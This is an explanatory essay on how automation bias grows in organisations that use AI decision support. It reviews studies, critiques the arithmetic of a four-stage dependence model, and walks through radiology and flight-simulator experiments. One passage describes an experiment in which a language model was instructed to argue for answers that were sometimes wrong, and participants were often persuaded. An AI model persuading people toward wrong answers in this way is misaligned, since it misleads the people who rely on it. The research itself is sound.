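# How automation bias develops over time in organisations that adopt AI decision support

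## What automation bias is, and what it means for it to grow

Automation bias is the tendency to accept or act on a machine's advice with less checking than the machine's reliability and the stakes justify. Psychologists described it among pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine, finance, recruitment and other fields where people use decision support, which is software that recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. The recommendation now often comes from an AI system. Organisations commonly keep the person as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, and how well that safeguard works depends on how much the person still checks after months or years in which the system has mostly been right.

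*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early demonstration of the bias. In 1992 Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulator with an engine fire and gave them an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake, so the effect of the automation is the difference between the two figures.

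### Errors of commission, errors of omission, and complacency

Suppose a clerk pays suppliers with the help of software that reads each invoice and recommends paying or holding it. The software recommends paying an invoice for 4,000. The clerk approves the payment without opening the purchase order, which is one click away and is for 400. This is an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Later, a supplier bills twice for one delivery, and the software does not flag the duplicate. Both invoices are on the clerk's screen, and she pays both. This is an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

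In each case, evidence against the machine was available, and Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as part of the concept. If nobody had filed the purchase order, the clerk would have made the same payment without any bias. The researchers also distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. A clerk who opens the purchase order, reads 400, and pays 4,000 because she assumes the software has information she lacks shows the strong form. Putting the purchase order next to the invoice might cure the weak form but would do little about the strong form.

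Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has seemed reliable. For example, a clerk who used to open the purchase order behind every large invoice might open only one in five after six months without problems. Researchers disagree about how far this differs from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, and examine both at the first failure after a run of correct operation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both with one theory of attention and find complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful for studying change over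 time, because monitoring can decline for months before the system produces a wrong output and the user misses it.

### What can change, and what can stay still

At least five quantities could change as people gain tenure, meaning how long or for how many sessions they have used a system. The table uses invented figures for an office where the software handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets 50 wrong.

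| Quantity | Definition | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's belief about how reliable the system is | The clerk thinks that 95 recommendations in 100 are right |
| Verification rate | Share of AI outputs that a person checks against independent evidence | She opens the purchase order for 400 of 1,000 invoices: 40% |
| Override rate | Share of AI recommendations that the person rejects or changes | She changes 20 of 1,000: 2% |
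| Error detection rate | Share of wrong AI outputs that the person catches | She catches 12 of the 50 wrong ones: 24% |
| Unaided performance | How well the person does the task with the AI switched off | She handles 92 invoices in 100 correctly when the software is down |

If the clerk picks her 400 invoices at random, 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations are among them, and if a check finds an error six times in ten, she catches 12. Her other eight overrides wrongly reject good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about German market listings, calls rejecting wrong advice a corrective override and rejecting right advice a detrimental override. It calls following right advice correct adherence and following wrong advice detrimental adherence. The override rate counts both kinds of override. The error detection rate covers only the cases in which the AI was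 wrong, so computing it requires knowing which cases those were. One way to know is to use seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among the real ones.

The verification rate can halve without any change in error detection. If the clerk learns which suppliers cause trouble and checks 200 invoices instead of 400, those 200 may still contain 20 of the wrong recommendations, and she may still catch 12. The override rate can fall just because the software has improved. Unaided performance can fall while the other measures stay the same, because they all describe work done with the software switched on. A lasting fall caused by reliance on the system is called skill erosion.

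There is also experimental evidence that how much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat trust as a state of mind and overreliance as a behaviour, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that trust can stay the same while reliance rises under complexity and uncertainty, and another that radiologists judged identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, yet relied on it just as much. Romeo and Conti report a study of dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24.1 per cent of the variance in reliance. A yearly survey of staff trust in the software would therefore be a poor substitute for counting how often staff check its advice.

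### When less checking is the right amount

A clerk who checks less than she did last year may be right to do so. Checking takes time, and it pays only when

(AI error rate) × (chance that a check finds the error) × (cost of an error) > (cost of the check).

Suppose software is wrong on 5 per cent of invoices, a check finds 60 per cent of the errors, and each undetected error costs the company 400. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 400 = 12 on average, so a clerk should check if doing so costs 10 in working time. If a better version of the software lowers the error rate to 3 per cent, the saving drops to 7.2 and the clerk should stop checking. At these costs, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 4.2 per cent. Automation bias begins when people check less than this rule requires.

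Automation bias grows, then, when the gap widens between the checking that the rule requires and the checking that people do. This can happen without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose the clerk rightly stops checking when the error rate falls to 3 per cent, but then a large supplier redesigns its invoices and the rate climbs back to 5. She still doesn't check, although the rule now requires her to. She has also lost her best way of finding out, because she learned the error rate from her own checks.

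The rule in this simple form undervalues checking because it counts only the errors that a check catches today. A check also provides information about the system and may keep the checker in practice. If the clerk gets out of practice and finds only 40 per cent of errors instead of 60, the saving at a 5 per cent error rate falls from 12 to 8, and by the rule she should stop checking. An organisation could follow the rule at every step and end up with staff who can no longer check.

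Researchers have applied the same kind of standard to real monitoring data. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out a cost function for a flight simulation with one automated task and compares how often participants looked at that task with the optimum. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had a higher cost under that function, which is evidence that they were not just sensibly saving effort. In that simulation, though, the optimal amount of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. A high cost of error can similarly keep checking worthwhile in the accounts office. If each error costs 40,000, a check costing 10 is still worth making when the software is wrong once in 2,000 invoices.

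Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* reproduces, that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. A missed error does not by itself show that the person looked too seldom. Without a standard for how often they should have looked, calling them complacent is little more than a reproach.

### Why the question is about organisations

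The rule doesn't specify whose costs count. The company loses 400 when a wrong payment goes out, while the clerk may lose only a little standing with her manager. If she feels the error as a loss of 100, a check is worth 3 to her and costs her 10. A workload target can also raise the cost of checking. When the queue is long enough, ten minutes on a purchase order may cost her 15, so even a check worth 12 is not worth making. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. Even so, the company may be getting far less checking than it would choose if it weighed the full 400 against the wage of a second clerk.

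Staffing decisions determine much of the effort of checking the software's output before anyone looks at an invoice. If a firm buys software to save labour and then cuts staff, each remaining check takes up a larger share of the remaining staff's time. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar long-term risk in healthcare, where departments may restructure their work around AI systems and reduce human oversight in the process.

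Training affects what people believe about the error rate. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which participants who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, though the latter group underrated the system. A firm that introduces a system by demonstrating its strengths puts its staff in the first group's position. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 participants selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling them that the system could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

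People may also overrate software because they never learn of its errors. A clerk who pays a duplicate invoice that the software missed may not hear about it, because an auditor finds it a year later and tells someone else. Others may know of errors and still trust the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system (not an AI system) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Despite substantial evidence that the accounts were wrong, people inside the institution found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the system was faulty.

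Kahn and colleagues also compare two American weapon systems to show how much depends on policy and training. The Army's management of its Patriot missile system inclined operators to trust the machine, while the Navy's management of its AEGIS combat system inclined operators to trust human judgement. Both inclinations have contributed to harm, so overriding the machine more often is not necessarily safer.

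### The present evidence, and how much of it comes from single sessions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias "persists with new AI tools". Here "persists" means that a problem familiar from older automation has carried over to AI, not that the bias lasts or grows in the people who use it. Its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, as the cost rule predicts, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI, which the rule alone does not explain.

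There is some tension here with Romeo and Conti, who conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. They base this largely on the experiment with the 93 participants, but telling people they are responsible is much milder than making them face an auditor, so the question seems open.

Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2015 and April 2025. Eleven of the studies are in healthcare. They had 19,774 participants in total, of whom 9,000 took part in a single study of aircraft identification. The effects of automation bias can be large. When 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology fellows and from about 86 to 27 per cent among the others. Across the studies, trust and task complexity were the main drivers of the bias and professional experience was the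 best protection, while explanations of the AI's reasoning often failed to help. In three of the studies, participants mostly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought, rather than deferring to the machine in general.

The most common measure in these studies is agreement with wrong recommendations, which is close to the reverse of the error detection rate and does not measure unaided performance. Romeo and Conti included only quantitative experiments, so their review leaves out qualitative accounts of working life. They do not report how long each of the 35 studies lasted, but most of the tasks (a set of scans, a batch of job candidates, a maze) look like work for one sitting, so most of the evidence probably comes from single sessions. One study in the review, by Duan and colleagues, does examine how trust develops over time, with 45 participants and a human playing the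 part of the AI. Participants tended to carry trust learned with one AI system over to the next, which would matter to any organisation that replaces its software every few years.

Related research has similar limits. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and that about a third simulated the AI. Studies of crowd workers hired for one task cannot show how reliance changes with time in a job. Bengio and colleagues call the lack of long-term evidence a key difficulty for policymakers, who cannot easily tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide without it.

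## The four-stage scheme and its rivals

Longterm Wiki's *Automation Bias Cascade Model* (2025) gives a timeline for the growth of automation bias. It divides an organisation's history with an AI system into four stages, from cautious early use to being unable to work without the system.

| Stage | Years | Verification rate | Override rate | Skill retained | Main mechanism | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
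| Introduction | 0–2 | 60–80% | 25–40% | 95–100% | Learning and evaluation | Easy |
| Familiarization | 2–5 | 30–50% | 10–25% | 70–90% | Efficiency pressure | Moderate |
| Dependence | 5–10 | 10–20% | 3–8% | 40–65% | Skill atrophy | Difficult |
| Lock-in | 10+ | under 5% | under 2% | under 30% | Structural dependence | Very difficult |

In the accounts office, Introduction would be the two years when the clerks are still learning what the software can do and open the purchase order behind most invoices. During Familiarization, the software has a good record and the manager wants a shorter queue, so the clerks check half the invoices at most. By Dependence, they rarely check, and lack of practice has made them worse at it. In Lock-in, none of the remaining staff could pay the suppliers without the software. According to the wiki, organisations rarely notice that they have reached Dependence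 until they try to go back, and leaving Lock-in takes outside intervention or a catastrophic failure.

A feedback loop drives the progression. Checking the AI's output takes time and helps only when it finds an error. The AI is usually right on routine cases, so most checks find nothing and people make fewer of them. They readily notice the time they save, but often don't discover the errors they miss until something goes badly wrong. With less practice they also get worse at checking, which makes later checks slower and less likely to find errors. All of this could happen gradually. The only evidence for distinct stages is the figures in the table, so the case for them depends on how good those figures are.

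There is little reason to rely on the scheme's numbers. Longterm Wiki, a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute led by Ozzie Gooen, launched in 2025. Language models write its text, so a percentage without a citation may be a model's guess. The entry on automation bias has not been peer reviewed and cites no specific studies. The source column in its table of parameters gives only kinds of source, such as "Expert performance studies" and "Longitudinal studies". A note in the entry's source file lists the quantitative section as unfinished. The scheme is a hypothesis, though a reader can check whether its numbers are consistent with each other.

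### Whether the figures agree

The wiki's best estimate of skill loss is 15 per cent a year, within a range of 10 to 25 per cent. If staff lose a fixed share *r* of their remaining skill each year, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill left at 10% loss a year | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| Skill left at 15% loss a year | 72% | 44% | 20% |
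| Skill left at 25% loss a year | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| Lowest figure for the stage that ends then | 95% | 70% | 40% |

At every rate in the wiki's range, skill is below the stage figures at all three dates. At the best estimate of 15 per cent, staff would fall to the skill level of Dependence after three years instead of five, and to that of Lock-in during the eighth year instead of after the tenth. An organisation that scheduled retraining by the stage table would start too late.

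The figures in the stage table closely fit a loss of 10 per cent a year if the loss begins only at the end of Introduction, when staff still have 95 per cent of their skill. They would then have 69 per cent left after five years and 41 per cent after ten. But the wiki doesn't mention a delayed start, and its own best estimate of 15 per cent a year gives 58 and 26 per cent with the same delay. The headline claim, that organisations may lose half or more of their capacity for independent verification within five years, fits a loss of 15 per cent a year from the first day, but not the stage table, in which staff have lost about a third of their skill by then.

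The timings also vary. The parameter table puts critical dependence at three years, while the stage table has Dependence starting after five. A diagram of the stages gives one to three years for the first transition, three to five for the second and five to ten for the last. If those are waiting times, Lock-in begins after 9 to 18 years, but the accompanying text says 5 to 15.

Most of the scheme's early decline in overrides could be staff learning to stop rejecting good advice. The wiki assumes that the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, so 15 recommendations in 100 are wrong. During Introduction, the stage it labels "Healthy skepticism", staff override 25 to 40 in 100. Even if they catch every error, 10 to 25 of those overrides reject good advice. Overrides could therefore fall from 40 to 15 in 100 without any loss of oversight.

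The wiki measures excessive trust as trust, the probability that people assign to the AI being right, minus the AI's accuracy. Initial trust is 65 per cent and accuracy is 85 per cent, so people start out trusting the system too little. After five years, the best estimate is that trust exceeds accuracy by 25 percentage points. That would put trust at 110 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. At that level of accuracy, trust can be at most 15 points too high.

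The equation behind these figures is

dT/dt = αS − βF + γN.

Here T is trust, S is the successes people perceive, F is the failures they detect, and N is the influence of other people's trust. The wiki sets α at 0.15 and β at 0.08. It gives no value for γ and no units for S, F or time, so the speed of change depends on the value and units a reader chooses.

If S and F are shares of all recommendations, the equation can be worked through without the influence of colleagues. On the wiki's assumption that people detect 30 per cent of failures, they notice 4.5 of the 15 wrong recommendations in every 100, and the other 95.5 recommendations look like successes. Trust then rises by 0.15 × 0.955 − 0.08 × 0.045, or about 0.14 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, trust climbs from 65 per cent to the system's true accuracy in about 17 months, and reaches 100 per cent after two and a half years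 and 135 per cent after five. If the unit is a month, trust reaches 100 per cent in ten or eleven weeks. If S instead counts individual successes, three good recommendations are enough. Only the yearly reading gives a speed at all similar to the stage table's, and even then trust passes 100 per cent halfway through, because nothing in the equation slows it as it nears that ceiling. Adding the influence of trusting colleagues would make it rise faster.

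The weights also mean that trust falls only when people notice failures in more than 65 out of 100 recommendations, so a system that was visibly wrong 60% of the time would still gain trust.

A small repair removes the impossible values. Let trust move towards the success rate that people perceive:

dT/dt = k(perceived success rate − T),

where k sets the speed. With the wiki's other assumptions, trust now settles at 95.5 per cent, about ten points above the true accuracy. If people check less and detect only 10 per cent of failures, it settles at 98.5. So the wiki's basic idea, that undetected errors lead to excessive trust, survives the arithmetic. The excess is smaller than the wiki's estimate, though, and it builds up without passing through any stages.

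### Older accounts of how trust develops

In 1994 Muir proposed that a person's trust in an unfamiliar machine develops in a fixed order. As Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Muir adapted the order from work by Rempel and colleagues on trust between people. Trust rests first on predictability, the consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation. It then rests on dependability, the sense that one can rely on the machine as a whole, and finally on faith, the expectation that it will perform in future situations its record doesn't cover. A clerk would first notice that the software treats similar invoices alike, then come to regard it as reliable, and finally let it handle a kind of invoice she has never seen it process.

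Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 with a simulated milk pasteurising plant. After each session, participants rated the machine on several qualities and on overall trust, and the researchers worked out whether predictability, dependability or faith best predicted overall trust at that point. Faith came first, then dependability, then predictability, which reversed the expected order. *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a plan for repeating the experiment, summarises the result the same way. The reversal makes some sense in hindsight, since a newcomer has no record from which to judge the machine's consistency.

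Lee repeated the experiment with a reprogrammed plant and 12 male students, ran a related study in a driving simulator, and then used the plant again with engineering students. Neither order appeared. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. A plausible order was therefore reversed in one experiment and absent from later ones, which is a good reason to be wary of the wiki's stages until somebody has observed them. Muir's claim is also much narrower. It concerns one person getting to know one machine, and it describes what trust rests on, not how often people check. It includes no dates and no point after which the process can't be reversed.

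The research that Lee reviews does contain evidence about reversal. In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, a fault lowered trust, which then recovered only partly. Other studies found a full recovery. Kraus and colleagues (2019) studied drivers of a car that steers itself but sometimes asks the driver to take over because of a system failure. Trust rose with error-free driving and fell only immediately after one of the rare requests. These results are hard to reconcile with the wiki's weights, under which a detected failure counts about half as much as a success. They also show that a person's trust can fall as well as rise within an experiment. They don't show whether someone who trusts the machine less will check it more, or whether she is still able to check it.

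In 2015, after reviewing studies published between 2002 and 2013, Hoff and Bashir proposed layers of trust instead of a sequence. In Lee's summary, dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, and situational trust varies with conditions such as workload, perceived risk and mood. Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust, which comes from knowledge of the system, into two kinds. Initial learned trust forms before use, from the system's reputation or experience with similar technology. Dynamic learned trust forms during use, from how well the system performs, and can change within a single interaction. The model has no fixed order apart from this division between before and during use, and a rise in trust need not be permanent.

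This model also describes individuals, but it shows a problem with the wiki's scheme. The wiki counts years since an organisation adopted a system, whereas learned trust depends on each person's experience. A clerk who joins in the eighth year has no experience with the organisation's system. She may start with high trust because her colleagues speak well of the software, or with low trust because her last employer's software was bad. An organisation could have used a system long enough to be well into the Dependence stage while many of its staff are in their first year, and an average verification rate for the whole office would hide the difference between them and longer-serving staff.

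In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey describe a feedback loop that comes closer to explaining why checking declines. A person with several things to do moves attention away from a system that has seemed reliable. Usually nothing bad happens, so the person learns to look even less next time. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, but a failure that stays hidden does nothing to restore attention. Since the loop needs competing tasks, it should run faster for a clerk who also answers the telephone than for one with nothing else to do. Its speed also depends on how often people notice failures, so it doesn't provide a general timetable.

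Organisations can slow the loop. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* uses a computer simulation of human performance to explain several laboratory findings, including the decline in monitoring and the effect of handing control back to the operator at intervals. Experiments had already shown that these interruptions can prevent complacency. In the accounts office, this might mean processing invoices by hand one morning a week. That could keep the clerks attentive, but it is less certain to restore skills they lost years ago.

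How far skill declines depends largely on whether practice can rebuild what is lost through disuse. The wiki's fixed yearly loss does not allow for this. *The Augmentation Trap Model*, from the University of Duisburg-Essen, describes a model with a rate of skill recovery, which deliberate practice, mentoring and periods of unassisted work can support. Skill can then settle at a steady level in the long run. As an invented example, suppose clerks lose 15 per cent of their remaining skill each year but regain 10 percentage points through practice. Their skill gradually levels off at about 67 per cent of its original level. After ten years they have about 73 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if they never practised.

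A steady level may still be a bad one. In the Duisburg-Essen model, AI can raise a firm's output in the short run but leave it lower in the long run than if the firm had never used AI, because expertise erodes. Managers delegate too much to AI when they judge results over too short a period or ignore what skill is worth to the workers themselves, and the workers are worse off in the long run. This mechanism does operate at the level of an organisation, and it doesn't require any lapse of attention by users.

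### Five accounts of change over time

These theories and the wiki's scheme allow for at least five accounts of how people's use of AI advice changes. More than one could hold in the same organisation. A falling verification rate is compatible with all of them, so telling them apart requires other measurements too.

**Staged decline** is the view that organisations pass through distinct stages towards a dependence that is hard to reverse. The best argument for it is about staffing rather than psychology. Suppose five clerks know how to process invoices without the software, and one of them leaves each year. For four years the office can recover easily, because anyone who remains can teach the others. When the fifth clerk leaves, recovery suddenly becomes much harder. None of the five has lost any skill, and the newcomers never had it, so measuring individuals over time would not reveal the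 problem. An accounting firm lost its skill in a similar way and discovered this once it no longer had its software. A study of the firm explains the loss with causal loops. The staffing argument supports the idea of a threshold, but its timing depends on turnover and training, and there is no reason to expect it at five or ten years in particular.

In the **continuous feedback** account, success reduces checking gradually, without thresholds. Parasuraman and Manzey's loop is the clearest example. The account's main attraction is that it requires only ordinary learning from incomplete evidence. For example, the clerk with 1,000 invoices a month, 50 of them wrong, catches 12 errors when she checks 400 at random and 3 when she checks 100. If she treats every invoice without a known error as correct, the software's apparent error rate drops from 1.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, although its accuracy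 has not changed. The apparent improvement gives her a reason to check even less. The loop weakens if she learns of errors in another way, for instance when suppliers complain.

Supporters of **rational adjustment** would reply that a sensible clerk divides the errors she catches by the number of invoices she has checked. That gives 3 per cent in both months, and if she knows that she finds six errors in ten, she can infer the true rate of 5 per cent. On this account, people check less because the system has proved reliable. The best argument for it is that checking is most valuable at the beginning, when nobody knows how reliable the software is and each check provides information as well as a chance to stop a wrong payment. Once the clerk knows the error rate reasonably well, she learns less from each further check. A perfectly careful person would therefore check a great deal at first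 and less later, even if the software never improved. In the wiki's own figures, people start by trusting an 85 per cent accurate system at 65 per cent, so they ought to trust it more as they learn.

This argument works best while the software and the invoices stay the same. People who are adjusting rationally would resume checking when conditions change, but the clerk did not when a large supplier redesigned its invoices. A record of falling checks under stable conditions cannot show whether people would resume checking if conditions changed.

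Under **fading influence**, people return to old habits and the system affects their decisions less over time. When a firm introduces software, it trains staff, managers ask about it, and staff make an effort to follow its advice. Later the managers turn to other things, but the old habits and incentives remain. Suppose the software recommends holding payments to a supplier who telephones angrily whenever money is late. After a few such calls, the clerk may go back to paying him on time, whatever the software recommends. Early mistakes by the system can also reduce its influence. Lee cites work by Manzey and colleagues in which early errors reduced both trust in an automated aid and use of it.

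A clerk who no longer reads the recommendations has no reason to check them against purchase orders, so here too the verification rate falls. But she is ignoring the software rather than deferring to it, and the risk is that she misses good advice. Warning her about automation bias would make matters worse. The best argument for this account is that a decision aid changes only one of the influences on a decision, and often not the one that matters most to the person making it. The account is most plausible where people can easily disregard the advice. It is less plausible where overriding the software requires a written explanation and accepting its advice takes one click, because people then have an incentive to accept.

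According to the **change of oversight method** account, experienced users replace one kind of checking with another. They learn where the system tends to fail and what a failure looks like, and they stop inspecting every output in the same way. The clerk might stop opening each purchase order and instead compare each supplier's total bills with its deliveries at the end of the month. That comparison could reveal a duplicate bill that the purchase order alone might not show, but the company would already have paid it and would have to recover the money.

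The case for this account is that experience teaches people a system's weak points as well as its average reliability, and they have no reason to keep a beginner's method. Whether the new method is better has to be tested, because a clerk may sincerely believe that she now recognises suspicious invoices at a glance and be wrong.

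## Radiologists reading mammograms with a simulated AI: bias within one session

All five accounts describe a change, so testing them requires knowing where people start. Single-session experiments can show this because the participants have had no time to grow dependent on the system. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers chose its suggestions.

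The simulated AI proposed a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, and the radiologist then chose a category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Number | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
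| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Given 12 wrong suggestions, a typical inexperienced reader gave the right category two or three times, and a very experienced one five or six times. The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Their experience helped a good deal but did not fully protect them from the bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* likewise concluded from earlier research that automation bias affects both novices and experts.

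The percentages in the right-hand column may understate how often radiologists detected wrong suggestions. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

Only part of the gap between the two columns is harm done by bad advice. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with reading without AI. Suppose inexperienced readers would have rated 60 per cent of these mammograms correctly by themselves. Good advice would then have raised their accuracy by 20 points and bad advice would have lowered it by 40, so only the 40 points would be harm. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the rest, the harm would be smaller.

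### Whether the first ten cases mattered

The opening run of correct suggestions gave every reader a reason to trust the system before it first misled her. A simple calculation shows how strong that reason could be. Someone who begins with no idea of a system's accuracy, regards every level from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and then sees it succeed *n* times out of *n* should estimate its accuracy at

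(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After ten successes, the estimated chance that the system is right is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, but its accuracy over the next 40 cases was 70 per cent. A reader who trusted it too much may therefore have reasoned sensibly from a misleading sample, as the rational adjustment account suggests. Even so, a one in twelve chance of error would normally justify a careful look when the patient may have cancer.

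The experiment cannot show whether the ten cases had this effect, because all 27 radiologists saw them. Testing this would require a second group whose first ten suggestions included errors. Average reading time fell over the session for both inexperienced and experienced readers. This could mean they were checking less, but people also get faster as they learn an unfamiliar interface.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did vary the adviser's early accuracy. Participants answered two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant.

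When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, advisers with better records were more persuasive. In the fifth conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that had been right half the time and 61 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, a better record gave no advantage. In the paper's summary figures, people followed the consistently wrong adviser 48 per cent of the time and the consistently right one 38 per cent.

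Good experience can increase reliance, but most of the reliance was there before participants had any record to go on. In the first conversation of the first experiment, the adviser that would always be right persuaded 80 per cent of the participants it disagreed with. By the fourth conversation, this had risen to 95 per cent, while the figure for the consistently wrong adviser had fallen from 56 to 35 per cent.

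Radiologists may learn more from an opening run of suggestions than these participants did. Participants in the first experiment got only 49 per cent of the questions right on their own, no better than guessing, so they had little basis for judging the adviser. A radiologist can compare each suggestion with her own reading of the image, so ten agreements in a row would give her some evidence of the AI's reliability even if nobody confirmed the answers.

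Early accuracy made little difference in another experiment, though, where participants could see for themselves whether the AI was right. In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment in which the effort of correcting the AI discouraged people from doing so, 2,784 participants compared figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports with the tables in those reports. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all contained errors for others. This had no meaningful effect on later performance, and neither did a bonus for accuracy. People's existing attitudes to AI predicted performance best, and three suggestions may be too few to change an attitude that someone has held for years.

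Some evidence points the other way. In Nourani's experiment, people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths first. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises Spatola's own research, in which growing reliance was associated with systems that gave direct answers but not with systems that supported people's own deliberation. People who had come to rely on the advice were later less able to detect even obvious errors in it. The article gives no figures, so the size of this effect is unclear.

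Dratsch's ten correct cases probably strengthened the radiologists' existing readiness to follow advice. An experiment reported in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* shows that people need little experience with an AI system before they defer to it. The more than 1,300 teachers who took part were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grading error when they believed an AI system had made it.

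### Twenty minutes in a flight simulator

An older experiment gives better evidence that monitoring can get worse within a session. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

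After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation had changing reliability. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups had been doing the same tasks for the same time. The result also fits poorly with the rational adjustment account, because some people in the constant condition had automation that was consistently poor, which gave them no good reason to check it less.

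When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, no matter how the reliability varied. This supports the theory that complacency comes from competition for attention. But the radiologists in Dratsch's study also had only one task, and they still followed most of the wrong suggestions, so competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

The difference may be due to how hard the output is to check. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that other researchers have found automation bias in single tasks and have suggested that it arises there when output is hard to verify. In the flight simulation, people who looked at the right moment could see a malfunction. A radiologist can study a mammogram at length and still be unsure of its category, and a confident suggestion may then decide her answer.

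### Experiments with an unaided baseline

Later experiments have included unaided readings, which Dratsch and colleagues lacked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports one from 2026, led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. Errors of omission increased with AI. Among 14 cancers that the product missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking showed that the rate at which they fixed their gaze on these cases also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second.

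With the AI, however, the same readers did better on 14 healthy cases in which the product had raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent unaided. So they did not simply follow the system's output. Using the AI may have made them more reluctant to recall any patient for further tests, which would both lower their detection of cancers and raise their accuracy on healthy cases. Their results on cancers that the AI correctly flagged could distinguish this explanation from deference to the AI, because general reluctance would make them miss more of those cancers and deference would make them miss fewer.

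*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which false alarms from an AI misled inexperienced readers of brain scans. The experiment had nine readers in all. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of the false-alarm scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3 per cent when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the study cannot establish that experts are immune. Together with Dratsch's results, however, it suggests that experience with the task protects people more than familiarity with the tool.

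Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. In about 7 per cent of cases, however, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after seeing wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

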